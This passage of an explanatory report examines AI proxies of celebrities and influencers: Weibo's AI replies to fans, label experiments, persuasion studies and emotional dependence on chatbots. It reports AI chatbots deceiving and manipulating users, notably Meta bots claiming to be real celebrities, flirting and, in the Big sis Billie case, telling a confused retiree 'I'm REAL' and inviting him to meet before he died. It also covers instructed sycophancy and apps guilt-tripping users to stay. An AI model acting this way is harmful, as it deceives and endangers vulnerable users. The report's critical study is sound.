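| The fan's loyalty | Loyal fans: 0.225 | Other users: 0.074 |
| The influencer's own replies | Influencer did not reply: 0.235 | Influencer also replied: 0.088 |
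| The influencer's field | Other fields: 0.266 | Technology: 0.044 |
| Whether the influencer was commercialised | No: 0.256 | Yes: 0.088 |

The effect was about three times as large for loyal fans as for other users, as one would expect if a reply draws on an existing bond. Loyal fans may also have more opportunity to respond because they see more of the influencer's posts, so any prompt to comment, even a phone notification, would increase their commenting more. This difference alone doesn't show whether fans were responding to the influencer or to the software.

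The effect of reply order is harder to explain without considering the influencer. The influencers had answered some comments themselves on 168 of the 448 posts in the sample. Where the AI agent had replied first, the effect was larger than average, at 0.208 in the full sample. Where the human had replied first, it was 0.055, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. That estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be close to average, but in the CEM sample the figure was only 0.021, well below that sample's average. The researchers explain this through social presence, the sense that the influencer is there, which they say an AI reply does little to increase once fans have seen the real person in the comments. Influencers who answer quickly may also have different audiences from those who don't.

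The effect was also weaker when the influencer had often replied before, and when there were many AI replies under the same post. Gao's explanation is that an influencer whose agent answers everyone looks desperate, while fans who get a rare reply "still feel the human touch". If he is right, an operator who sends more replies to please more fans weakens the effect of each reply.

### How far the Weibo result goes

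The main analysis covers posts from the first day each influencer used the agent, when an AI reply was still a novelty. The researchers tested whether novelty explained the result in three ways. First, they looked at fans who got a second reply at least five days after the first. Over the following week, these fans commented on about 0.71 more posts than similar fans who had never had a reply, or about 0.1 more a day, so the second reply seems to have increased commenting about as much as the first.

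The effect was smaller in the other two tests. When the researchers returned to the same influencers' posts in November and December 2024, a first AI reply led a fan to comment on 0.028 extra posts a day. For 91 influencers who adopted the agent in January and February 2025, the figure was 0.016. The researchers treat both results as evidence that the effect lasts, because both are statistically significant. But at 0.016, a fan would comment on one extra post about every two months, compared with one every nine days in the original sample.

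Part of the drop may come from the method, since the later analyses follow each fan for about two months, roughly twice as long as the main analysis, which spreads a two-week effect over more days. The later commenters may also have been generally less active. Neither seems likely to explain a sixfold drop. The estimate of 0.107 probably describes the first weeks of a new feature, and fans will probably react much less to an AI reply from an established agent.

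The researchers did not assign replies at random, because Weibo's agent chose who got one. They examined 22,645 comments to work out how it chose, and found that neither the tone, length and topic of a comment nor the fan's popularity and past activity predicted a reply. This is reassuring, though the agent could have used something they couldn't see. Fans without a reply might also have noticed the replies to others and changed their own behaviour, so the researchers ran the comparison again with fans who had commented in May 2024, before the agent existed. The effect was still there.

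They also checked whether fans had simply mistaken the AI for the influencer. In a separate survey on a Chinese research platform, they showed 300 people a labelled reply, and 83% thought it was entirely AI-written, with little or no involvement by the influencer. Most fans who noticed the tag probably understood it. But the survey respondents had been asked to look at a single example, which is different from seeing a notification from a favourite singer.

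The study has two larger gaps. First, it measured comments, not feelings. Someone who comments more may feel closer to the influencer, but may also be hoping for another reply or testing what the agent will say. The analysis used none of the parasocial scales, so it can't show that anyone's bond grew stronger. Second, the study compared an AI reply with silence, so it can't show whether fans gain as much from a proxy's answer as from the person's. The result is useful to a creator choosing between a proxy and no reply, but of little use to one who is thinking of handing over replies she now writes herself.

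The replies were also single public messages of a sentence or two. A fan who talks to a proxy in private for an hour each night is in a very different situation.

### Whether a real person behind the persona matters

Weibo has also tried a bot that represents no one, CommentRobot, which comments on users' posts under its own name. INFORMS's *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* summarises a study by Gao and two colleagues, who found that other people engaged more with a post after the bot had commented on it, but the person who wrote the post did not become more active. On the same platform, AI comments from influencers' accounts did make their recipients more active. This is the nearest thing to a direct comparison, and it supports the view that the influencer's identity matters. The comparison is imperfect because CommentRobot commented on people's own posts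 while the influencers' agents answered comments, and the two studies measured different kinds of activity.

Experiments with celebrity likenesses better isolate the effect of identity. *Celebrity-as-a-Service* (Yuan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on customer service with digital twins, avatars that replicate a particular person. When the avatar resembled a celebrity, people thought it more capable, benevolent and trustworthy, and they engaged with it more. This held whether an AI or a human controlled the avatar, even though the likeness did not improve the service. People also reacted less negatively to the avatar's mistakes when it looked like the celebrity. An earlier conference paper by Yuan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used a digital version of the actor Hugh Jackman as the service agent. The more people saw it as a celebrity, the more ability, benevolence and integrity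 they attributed to it.

One of the team, Alan Dennis, has also tested the effect of interactivity. The University of Warwick's *Remaking Public Service*, a report on a seminar he gave, describes an experiment in which a digital Jackman or a digital human who wasn't famous delivered a message about skin cancer. Both the celebrity and the interactivity made people trust the message and enjoy the experience more. People who trusted the message more were more inclined to follow its advice, for example by getting their skin checked.

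This effect could help a public health campaign, but it does not depend on the advice being sound. Fans of the fitness creator in the earlier example would probably trust her proxy's answer about beta blockers more because it came from her likeness, and would be slower to hold a mistake against it. The group's own summary, Indiana University's *Celebrity Digital Humans in Customer Service*, notes that the work raised concerns about manipulating users. The experiments measured trust in a service agent, and participants did not need to be Jackman's fans. The results show that a familiar identity has an effect from the first encounter, but not how repeated conversations would affect an attachment that has lasted for years.

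By contrast, a group of studies found little difference between human and virtual influencers. Stein and colleagues obtained average scores of 3.09 for a digital streamer and 3.00 for a human one on a five-point scale of parasocial interaction. This is weak evidence that people don't need a real person, because the digital streamer, CodeMiko, copied the movements of a human performer, Youna Kang, as she played. The study in effect compared two human performances, one with a computer-generated face. Viewers also enjoyed the digital streamer's video less (2.69 against 3.10), and Stein and colleagues suspect that novelty raised the digital streamer's parasocial scores.

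A longer Dutch experiment has the same limitation. MediaCat's *Study*, an article in the marketing trade press, reports that the researchers assigned 185 young women to follow either a human or a virtual influencer for a month, with a post or story every day and five questionnaires. Both groups went through the same stages of attachment, from first impressions to making the influencer part of their own identity. On the last day the researchers told them that they had seen the final post, and the two groups reported similar distress at the "breakup". But the researchers had created the virtual influencer by running the human influencer's photos through a cartoon filter on Snapchat and adding hashtags that marked her as virtual, and the two profiles were otherwise the same. The study suggests that people can grow attached over a month to a face that doesn't look human, though both versions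 used the same human influencer's material.

Not every study finds even this. In *Artificial Presence, Real-Life Influence*, Saumer, Neureiter and colleagues (2025) showed 443 people in Britain aged 16 to 26 an influencer giving advice about insomnia. Parasocial interaction was strongest with a real human, weaker with a realistic computer-generated figure and weakest with a cartoon-like one. People with stronger parasocial responses were also more willing to act on the advice. The topic may explain why these results differ from the others. Viewers can watch someone play a horror game with little belief in her life outside it, but they may find advice about insomnia more convincing from someone who can experience it.

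The best evidence that people can become attached without a human performer comes from Neuro-sama, an animated streamer whose speech a language model generates. In *My Favorite Streamer is an LLM*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 334 of her fans, interviewed 12 and analysed chat from her streams. Almost all the fans surveyed said they were fond of her (99%) and that her streams comforted them (98%). Most agreed that she was a technical project by excellent developers (72%), and about as many called her a virtual friend (70%) or an "electronic daughter" in need of care (69%). Ye and colleagues call this a transparent parasocial relationship, because the fans are attached to her while fully aware that she is an AI.

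Neuro-sama answers her viewers. Questions and commands were the largest category of messages in her chat, at 26%, while viewers of two comparable human streamers mostly reacted to what was happening. This fits the expectation that a reply encourages people to write again.

The survey recruited volunteers through fan groups and offered a Neuro-sama plush toy as a prize, so its percentages don't show how the average viewer would feel. But the study does show that people can become strongly attached to an openly artificial figure. People still play some part in this attachment. One fan explained that discussions with her developer had made Neuro-sama seem like someone "whose growth is being cared for". Fans valued her consistency most. A human who performs through an avatar can slip out of the role, but Neuro-sama has no performer behind her, and Ye and colleagues argue that this consistency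 takes the place of human authenticity.

That argument does not easily apply to a proxy. Neuro-sama is whatever she consistently does, so she can't misrepresent anyone. A singer's proxy may be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, because fans can compare it with the singer. They are already attached to her, and the proxy may or may not make her seem closer.

Korean pop music has examples of both reactions. HanCinema's *New Service Provides AI-generated Celebrity Phone Calls* describes the "private call" that the games company NCSoft sold through its fan platform, Universe. Fans chose an idol and a theme, such as comfort, and received a call of up to 28 seconds in which a rather stiff artificial voice told them to work hard or to say if they were in trouble. Some four million people reportedly signed up before the launch. The number reflects how much fans wanted a call from an idol, but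 they signed up before hearing one, so it doesn't measure whether the calls satisfied them.

In December 2024 the reaction was much worse. allkpop's *Will Fans embrace AI-Generated K-pop Fan Calls* (2024) reports that the company MINIRECORD had announced a chance to win a fan call with the group ATEEZ, and many fans were angry when they learned from the details that the calls would be with AI versions of the members. This is one episode, recorded by a fan news site, but it fits the Weibo finding that AI replies had no detectable effect once the influencer had answered in person. Weibo users who got an AI reply would almost certainly have heard nothing otherwise, whereas the ATEEZ fans had thought they might talk to the members and were disappointed to be offered an AI call instead.

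## What fans know, and what a label changes

The ATEEZ fans could object to the AI calls because they found out about them before any took place. Fans of other public figures often know less. Someone talking to a proxy can hold four separate false beliefs: that a human is writing, that the public figure is present or has read the message, that the figure holds the view expressed, and that the proxy feels something for the fan.

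An "AI" label corrects only the belief that a human is writing. Suppose a singer's proxy has this label beside the singer's name, and a fan writes that she has a place on a nursing course but would rather spend her savings moving to the city to sing. The proxy replies, "I read this twice. I nearly took the safe job too, and I say go. I'm so proud of you."

| False belief | What encourages it here | What would correct it |
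|---|---|---|
| A human is writing | Fluent, personal wording | The "AI" label |
| The singer has read the message | "I read this twice" | A notice that she does not see messages |
| The singer would give this advice | "I say go" | A link to where she said it, or a notice that she has not approved the answer |
| The proxy cares about the fan | "I'm so proud of you" | A proxy that does not claim to have feelings |

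Some fans will infer that the public figure had little or no part in a labelled reply, as most people in the Weibo survey did about an influencer. Working out whose advice the reply contains is harder. A fan who knows that software wrote it can still reasonably assume that the singer taught the software her opinions, since that is what an authorised proxy is supposed to offer. The fan may then give up the nursing course on the advice of a general language model.

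People can also know that a partner is artificial and still believe it has an inner life. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, quotes a member whose companion runs on Anthropic's model Claude. She wrote that in every interaction he has to choose between being Claude and being "Aiden", her husband. She knew he was an AI and still described him as having conflicting loyalties. Whether any AI system could have feelings is disputed, but when a proxy is built to sound like a warm singer, its warm words are poor evidence that it has them.

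### Meta's celebrity chatbots

A label is of little use if the proxy contradicts it. In August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described several weeks of testing on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Reporters found dozens of chatbots that used the names and likenesses of Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway, Selena Gomez and others. The bots often insisted they were the real performers, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the tester to meet. When asked for intimate pictures, the bots of adult celebrities produced photorealistic images of those celebrities in lingerie or in the bath.

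Users had made many of these bots with Meta's tool, but a product leader in the company's generative AI division had made at least three, including two of Swift. The counts displayed on her bots added up to more than 10 million interactions. That total includes her invented characters, such as a dominatrix, and one person can account for many interactions, so it doesn't show how many people thought they were talking to Swift.

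Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the employee had made the bots for product testing. He blamed the lingerie pictures on the company's failure to enforce its own policies. Meta's rules prohibited "direct impersonation", but Stone said celebrity characters were acceptable if Meta had labelled them as parodies. Reuters found that some had no label. Meta deleted about a dozen bots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before Reuters published its article, and Stone would not comment on the removals.

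The parody label should have made it clear that users were not talking to Swift. But when told that the tester was single, one of the labelled Swift bots asked whether he liked blonde girls and suggested that they write a love story about him and "a certain blonde singer". A user has to weigh one word on a profile against everything the bot writes. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA also saw a danger to the stars, who already have to deal with stalkers. Some users may become romantically attached to a bot that claims to be a real celebrity, and they could then try to find that celebrity.

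### Big sis Billie

In autumn 2023 Meta introduced Billie, an AI "older sister" with the likeness of the model and television personality Kendall Jenner. She was one of 28 AI characters, many of them affiliated with athletes, rappers and influencers. Meta deleted the characters within a year but kept a variant called Big sis Billie on Facebook Messenger. It had a stylised picture of another dark-haired woman and opened conversations with the same words as the original. Meta says this version does not purport to be Jenner, so it was not a proxy in the full sense, though it was based on one.

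Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in New Jersey, began messaging a Meta chatbot in early 2025. He had had a stroke in 2017 and had recently become confused, and his wife had booked a dementia screening. Horwitz (2025) reports the conversation in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using a transcript that the family provided. The bot flirted, told him it had feelings for him and proposed that they meet. He asked repeatedly whether she was real, and it replied, "I'm REAL". It gave him an address and a door code. On 25 March he hurried out in the dark to catch a train to New York, fell near a university parking lot and injured his head and neck. He died three days later.

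The chat did open with a notice that AI had generated the messages, but the bot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. Next to her picture was a blue check mark, which Meta uses to signal that a profile is authentic. When Wongbandue's daughter opened the chat after his fall, she saw at once that it was an AI. She told Horwitz that she could accept a bot giving her father what he wanted to hear, "but why did it have to lie?" His case shows what can happen when a user doubts the label, asks the bot, and gets a false answer. Because he was ill, it can't show how most people read such a label.

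Horwitz also obtained Meta's internal standards for chatbot behaviour, a document of more than 200 pages that did not prohibit bots from telling users they were real people or proposing to meet them. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found Meta's characters still doing both. The OECD's *Elderly Man Dies After Being Lured by Meta AI Chatbot* (2025) classes the case as an AI incident, on the grounds that the bot's deception led directly to the injury and death.

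### Paid chatters

Fans can be just as wrong about who is writing to them when the writer is human. OnlyFans is a subscription platform, best known for sexual content, where fans pay to see creators' posts and exchange private messages with them. *contract, 230, and lack of specificity defeat “chat scam” claims against OnlyFans* (2026) describes subscribers' allegations that agencies managing the creators pay chatters to write most or all of those messages. The chatters allegedly work from scripts like those used in call centres, meant to get as much money as possible from each fan, and use software that lets a team share one creator's account and see the fan's earlier conversations and preferences.

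An "AI" label would be false here and would correct nothing, because these fans were right that a human was writing. They object that the writer was not the person they thought it was.

The Village Voice's *OnlyFans, Chatter Scams, and the Long Road to England* recounts how two subscribers in Illinois became suspicious. One noticed wrong details, repeated mistakes and similar replies. The other realised that nobody with hundreds of thousands of fans could keep up such conversations alone. Brian Berkey, who teaches ethics at Wharton, called the practice "a paradigm case of a deceptive business practice". OnlyFans maintains that creators may hire whomever they like to manage their accounts and that chatters do not work for the platform.

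The two men sued, but a judge ruled that the terms of service required them to bring their claims in England (Bloomberg Law, *OnlyFans Sheds Suit Over Direct Message Feature on Forum Grounds*, 2025). A similar suit, filed in California in July 2024 (*OnlyFans Lawsuit Alleges Subscribers Unknowingly Talk with Paid 'Chatters'*), was allowed to proceed there. The judge ruled that sending Californians to English courts would substantially diminish their right to bring a class action (Bloomberg Law, *OnlyFans Must Defend Against False Ad Class Action in California*, 2025).

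The court first dismissed the California case in December 2025 but allowed the plaintiffs to revise their complaint. According to *OnlyFans Defeats “Chatter Scam” Claim* on Eric Goldman's blog, the court also penalised the plaintiffs' lawyers $13,000 in total because one of them had used ChatGPT to help write the briefs and nobody had checked the citations, some of which ChatGPT had invented.

In the second ruling, in May 2026, the court permanently dismissed the fraud and racketeering claims and most of the contract claims, according to internetcases' *OnlyFans “chatter” fraud case survives in part* (2026). The plaintiffs may still revise two contract theories against OnlyFans and an unfair competition claim against the agencies. One privacy claim against the agencies survived, under a US law that bars video services from disclosing who watched what. Fans had sent their full names and photographs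 of their faces, and the agencies allegedly let chatters see these along with the videos each fan had requested.

The fraud claims failed partly because the plaintiffs had not specified which statements each of them had seen and relied on. The fraud claims against OnlyFans also failed because the company had disclosed the use of third parties. A disclosure can protect a company in court even if its customers never noticed it. The button inviting fans to "direct message with this user" was not a contractual promise because it was not part of the terms of service. But the judge accepted that OnlyFans could be liable for its own promises of "authentic" connections, despite the US law that generally shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

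An agency that already has scripts, shared accounts and a record of every conversation has most of what it needs to replace its chatters with a language model. How far agencies have done so is unclear. Goldman, a law professor, expects many more lawsuits over undisclosed AI in conversations that people thought were with humans. If an unlabelled proxy replaced a chatter, a fan who wrongly believed they were talking to the public figure would also be wrong to think they were talking to a human, and probably would not notice the change.

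### What a label costs the creator

Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 79% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. But people tend to respond less warmly to content labeled as AI, which gives creators a reason to avoid labels.

The largest body of evidence on creators comes from Stephan Carney, Ignacio Riveros and Stephanie Tully of the University of Southern California. They analysed engagement on TikTok after the platform introduced a policy on disclosing AI-generated content, and ran eight experiments with plans registered in advance. (An earlier version of the paper, *Made with AI* (2025), had six.) Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement* reports that, across 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, disclosure was associated with 7–8% fewer likes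 and about 7% less engagement overall. Creators who disclose may post different things from creators who don't, so the case that disclosure caused the drop depends mostly on the experiments.

Those experiments also tested why engagement fell. People thought a creator who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and they felt 14.5% less connected to the creator. Doubts about quality and a general dislike of AI did not explain the drop. The penalty disappeared when the post named a tool that people think takes skill to use, such as Photoshop's Neural Filters.

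This is a problem for proxies, whose purpose is to save the public figure effort. A creator could say that she spent months correcting her proxy's answers, and the experiments suggest that this would help, but she could not truthfully say that she put any effort into the reply a particular fan received.

Emotional content loses the most appeal when people believe AI was involved in making it. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* describes two online experiments, with 325 and 371 participants, who looked at Instagram profiles whose content the researchers had labelled as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* reports that both AI labels reduced engagement, most strongly for emotional content. *The AI-Authorship Effect* reports seven preregistered experiments on marketing messages. When people believed that an AI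 had written an emotional message, they saw it as inauthentic, felt moral disgust, and were less loyal to the sender and less likely to recommend it. The effect was weaker for factual messages.

*The AI-Authorship Effect* also reports that the penalty shrank when the AI signed the message itself or had only edited it. People seem to object most when someone signs their own name to feelings that a machine wrote. Lennybot, whose name shows that it is a bot, should therefore cause less offence than a singer's condolence message that later turns out to be automated. A creator who hides the proxy avoids the penalty for labelling it only until fans find out.

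*The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* reports a randomised field experiment in which more than 1.8 million consumers saw virtual influencers with or without a label disclosing that the influencers were AI. Disclosure reduced clicks on links and the number of people who watched at least three seconds of a video, especially for the most realistic influencers. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people had expected a human and felt let down. But among people who had dealt with virtual influencers before, realistic, labelled influencers got more engagement than less human-looking ones. The drop in engagement may therefore fade as audiences get used to proxies. However, a proxy with a real singer's voice is about as realistic as such a system can be, and her fans have expectations that viewers don't have of an unknown face in an advertisement.

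Some studies find no penalty. Tubefilter (2026) mentions two from 2025. In one, labels "did not significantly change" how users engaged. In the other, plain AI labels had little effect on whether people said they would engage with a post. A fall of 7% is easy to miss without a very large sample. The penalty may also be smaller when the post comes from a stranger, since the USC experiments trace it to a weaker connection with the creator, and people have little connection with a stranger to weaken.

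### Why labelled replies still worked on Weibo

These results seem to conflict with the Weibo study, in which labelled AI replies made fans comment more. But the label experiments compared AI content with content that people believed a human had made, while the Weibo study compared an AI reply with no reply. Both results make sense if fans prefer a reply from the person to a labelled AI reply, and a labelled AI reply to no reply.

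The effort explanation also fits. An AI label makes a video less valuable to followers because they assume the creator made it herself. An automatic reply doesn't disappoint them in the same way, because hardly anyone expects a star with millions of followers to answer a comment. All the AI replies on Weibo were tagged, so the researchers could not measure the effect of the tag itself. The replies might have had a larger effect without it.

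If a creator hands over replies that she now writes herself, the label experiments are the better guide to how her fans will react.

### Labels and influence

A fan who feels less connected to a labelled proxy may still take its advice. The newest persuasion experiments suggest that an AI label barely weakens a chatbot's influence.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Everyone used the same chatbot. One group saw no notice, and another saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout. A third saw the same label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method of persuasion and the order to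 conceal its goal.

| What participants saw | Average rise in support |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

Of the participants who saw only the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but they learned nothing new from it, because 98–99% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Almost 30% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. People did learn something new from the instructions, which cut the effect by half. The instructions also made people rate the chatbot as colder and the conversation as more manipulative, and think worse of the campaign behind it. The researchers disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, so it is unclear which mattered most. The effect of such notices might also wear off if people saw them every day.

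An earlier experiment with written messages had a similar result. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the people who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved.

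Fans talk to proxies more about their own lives than about policy. The closest experiment to these conversations is in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Over eight messages, each of the 2,610 participants talked to a chatbot about a real conflict they had with another person. The researchers had told the chatbot to treat the participant's behaviour as justified. Some participants saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and another group also read that this harms relationships and well-being.

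The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, see it as slightly less objective and want slightly less to use it again. But none of the notices made people noticeably less sure they were in the right or more willing to apologise. The notices also did not change how understood and cared for people felt.

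Disclosure worked against political persuasion but not against flattery. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants learned exactly which conclusion the chatbot was meant to steer them towards, and could resist it. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants read only that the chatbot *might* agree with them when they were wrong, and anyone can accept that while thinking it is right in their own case. People also want to hear that they behaved well, but they don't usually have a similar wish to be persuaded of a planning or tax policy. A fan whose favourite singer's proxy tells her that her ex was entirely to blame is in the position of Ibrahim and colleagues' participants, with the added influence of the singer's name.

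Knowing that a figure is artificial doesn't stop people from measuring themselves against it. In *Disclosures and literacy as determinants of AI-influencer recognition and well-being* (2026), University of Vienna researchers varied whether young adults first received a short lesson about AI-generated influencers and whether they saw a disclosure with them. Both helped participants recognise the influencers as AI, but those who recognised them still compared themselves with the influencers in ways associated with lower well-being. People who felt they knew more after the lesson reported better well-being, so explaining how the images are made may help where a label doesn't.

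### Whether a fan who knows is deceived

An operator can argue that a fan who reads the label and keeps talking is not deceived, because she knows that software is writing and has chosen the conversation as she might choose a novel. Berkey objected to paid chatters because customers did not get what they were told they were getting, and that objection does not apply to a proxy that is open about what it is. Neuro-sama's fans are devoted to a streamer they know is a program, which shows that people can enjoy such a relationship without misunderstanding it.

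The usual reply is that knowing a partner is an AI does not stop people from feeling close to it. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested this with 492 German university students in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. Each student spent 15 minutes taking turns with a partner to answer questions, some of them increasingly personal. The partner's answers were prepared in advance and came from either real students or a language model playing fictional students. When participants thought the partner was human, they felt closer to the AI than to the real students after the personal questions, apparently because the AI's answers contained more personal details. When told the partner was an AI, participants wrote shorter answers and felt less close, but they still felt some closeness.

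Michigan State University's *Why consumers connect with AI influencers* describes participants who knew that an influencer was AI-generated and still judged her by whether they liked her, trusted her or felt that she understood them. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found that users' conversations with AI mattered to them emotionally even though they knew it was artificial. Many had turned to it when they were isolated or vulnerable.

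These findings show that knowing a proxy is an AI doesn't guarantee a fan's safety. A label can leave the fan's bond with the proxy mostly intact without reducing the proxy's influence, so an operator can't cite the label as proof that the fan's decisions were unaffected. The findings don't show that a labelled proxy deceives anyone, because people can respond emotionally without holding a false belief, as they do when they cry at films.

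The comparison with fiction also fails in one important way, because the singer, unlike a film character, is a real person. A fan who knows that a proxy wrote to her may still come away thinking that the singer opposes vaccines, or would approve of her giving up nursing. She would then have been deceived about a real person, even though she knew the conversation was artificial.

Repeating the label more often would not correct that belief, and may do harm. Several laws require chatbots to tell users that they are not human, in some cases at regular intervals. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes an opinion paper in which the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and a colleague argue that such reminders will do little for people who knowingly sought out a chatbot, and could add to the distress of people who are already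 isolated. They did not test this in an experiment, but their argument fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's findings, since people who already know they are talking to an AI learn nothing from being told again.

Fans would learn more if operators told them that the singer never sees their messages and has not approved the answers, and what the proxy has been instructed to achieve. Operators have little reason to volunteer this. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, the notice that reduced the chatbot's influence also led participants to support stronger penalties against the campaign that had sent the chatbot.

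## Emotional dependence and the loss of a proxy

Fans can become emotionally dependent on a proxy even when they know exactly what it is. Emotional dependence is reliance on a conversation partner that causes distress when the partner is absent or crowds out other parts of life. A person can enjoy a proxy, or use it heavily, without depending on it. Suppose one fan talks to a singer's proxy for two hours every evening, still sees her friends, and reads a book when the service is down. Another fan talks to it for only twenty minutes a day, but she is dependent on it because she can't sleep if she misses a night and has stopped answering her sister's calls.

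Hwang and colleagues define three signs that researchers also look for in behavioural addictions such as gambling. Even without enjoying the activity, a person may be preoccupied with it (salience), need more and more of it to get the same effect (tolerance), and feel bad when they stop (withdrawal).

Attachment also differs from dependence. HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises the work of Julian De Freitas, who studies consumer psychology at Harvard Business School. He argues that people attached to a companion chatbot want to stay close to it, miss it when it is unavailable and turn to it for comfort. They may also draw enough security from it to cope better with the rest of their lives.

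Almost nobody has measured dependence on a proxy of a real person. The evidence is about companion chatbots and general assistants such as ChatGPT, so any conclusion about fans involves some guesswork.

### The steps towards dependence

Researchers worry that a fan who already feels a bond with a public figure will gradually see less of other people after talking to a proxy that is always available, replies without friction and remembers earlier conversations. Some steps in this path have much better evidence than others.

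It is plausible but untested that a fan's existing attachment to a public figure worsens emotional dependence on a proxy. On Character.AI, users create and talk to chatbot characters, many of which represent existing fictional or public figures. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) argues that the platform draws on users' long-standing attachments, whereas users of Replika, a companion app, start a new relationship with an invented partner. Bhat analysed an anonymous survey of 344 Character.AI users and found recurring themes of compulsive use, confused boundaries and emotional substitution, in which a character takes the place of human support. The survey shows that these experiences occur, but not how common they are or whether an earlier attachment makes them worse.

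Hwang and colleagues offer some indirect support. After they surveyed people with AI companions, 110 participants talked to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week they began to see it more like them. If people carry expectations from one artificial partner to another, fans may well carry theirs from a singer to her proxy, especially since the AI replies on Weibo affected loyal fans most.

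A proxy also answers at any hour. In Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, public health researcher Linnea Laestadius says that round-the-clock validation carries "an incredible risk of dependency". No trial has varied a chatbot's hours of availability, so the link to dependency rests on expert judgement. Operators can also prompt users to return. A columnist in The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, chatted on Character.AI with an unauthorised version of Maddie Ziegler, a dancer known from reality television. A day later, the columnist received an email in which the character swore and asked where the columnist was. De Freitas's paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites an audit in which five of six major companion apps tried to stop users from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty.

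The best evidence concerns the warmth of the replies. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They made five versions of the chatbot with a steering vector, which directly changes a language model's internal activity. The coldest version was formal and distant. The warmest joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user, much as a proxy of a friendly singer would.

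On a scale from 0 to 100, people who talked to a warm version reported 6 points more sadness when conversations ended than people who talked to a cold one. They also relied on it slightly more and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effect, and the warmest version put some people off.

However, the warm chatbots became less appealing. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. Meanwhile, participants became sadder at parting, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which addiction researchers have described in drug users and gamblers. They classified participants by whether their wanting had risen and whether their liking had risen.

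| | Wanting rose | Wanting did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency. About one more person developed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. The figure was one in 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics. The classification concerns the direction of change, and a slight rise in sadness could be enough, so these people were not necessarily dependent in the full sense.

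At the end, the researchers also let participants say goodbye to the chatbot, which took a little of their time. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people in a separate study who had talked to it only once.

Memory seems to matter less than one might expect. Kirk and colleagues let some chatbots use a participant's earlier conversations. Participants noticed, rating these chatbots' memory at 84 out of 100 compared with 33 for chatbots without access, and saw them as slightly more like a friend. But memory had almost no effect on most of the outcomes, perhaps because a warm chatbot seems to know the user anyway. If this also applies to proxies, a fan's attachment to a singer's proxy would depend more on its tone than on what it remembers. Four weeks may be too short for shared history to become valuable, though. When the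 companion app Chai tested a 14-day limit on visible chat history, users objected that they wanted to return to older conversations.

### Less contact with other people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by MIT and OpenAI, measured dependence on a chatbot. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. The dependence questionnaire, scored from 1 to 5, covered distress at being separated from the chatbot and the feeling of needing it. Most participants scored low, and the average was 1.45 after the first week.

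People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and socialising less. The regression coefficients for daily time were 0.10 for dependence, 0.03 for loneliness (on a scale from 1 to 4) and −0.05 for socialising (on a scale from 0 to 5). But participants chose how long to talk, so the cause could run the other way, with lonely people choosing longer conversations. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in both loneliness and socialising over the month could have been due to the season.

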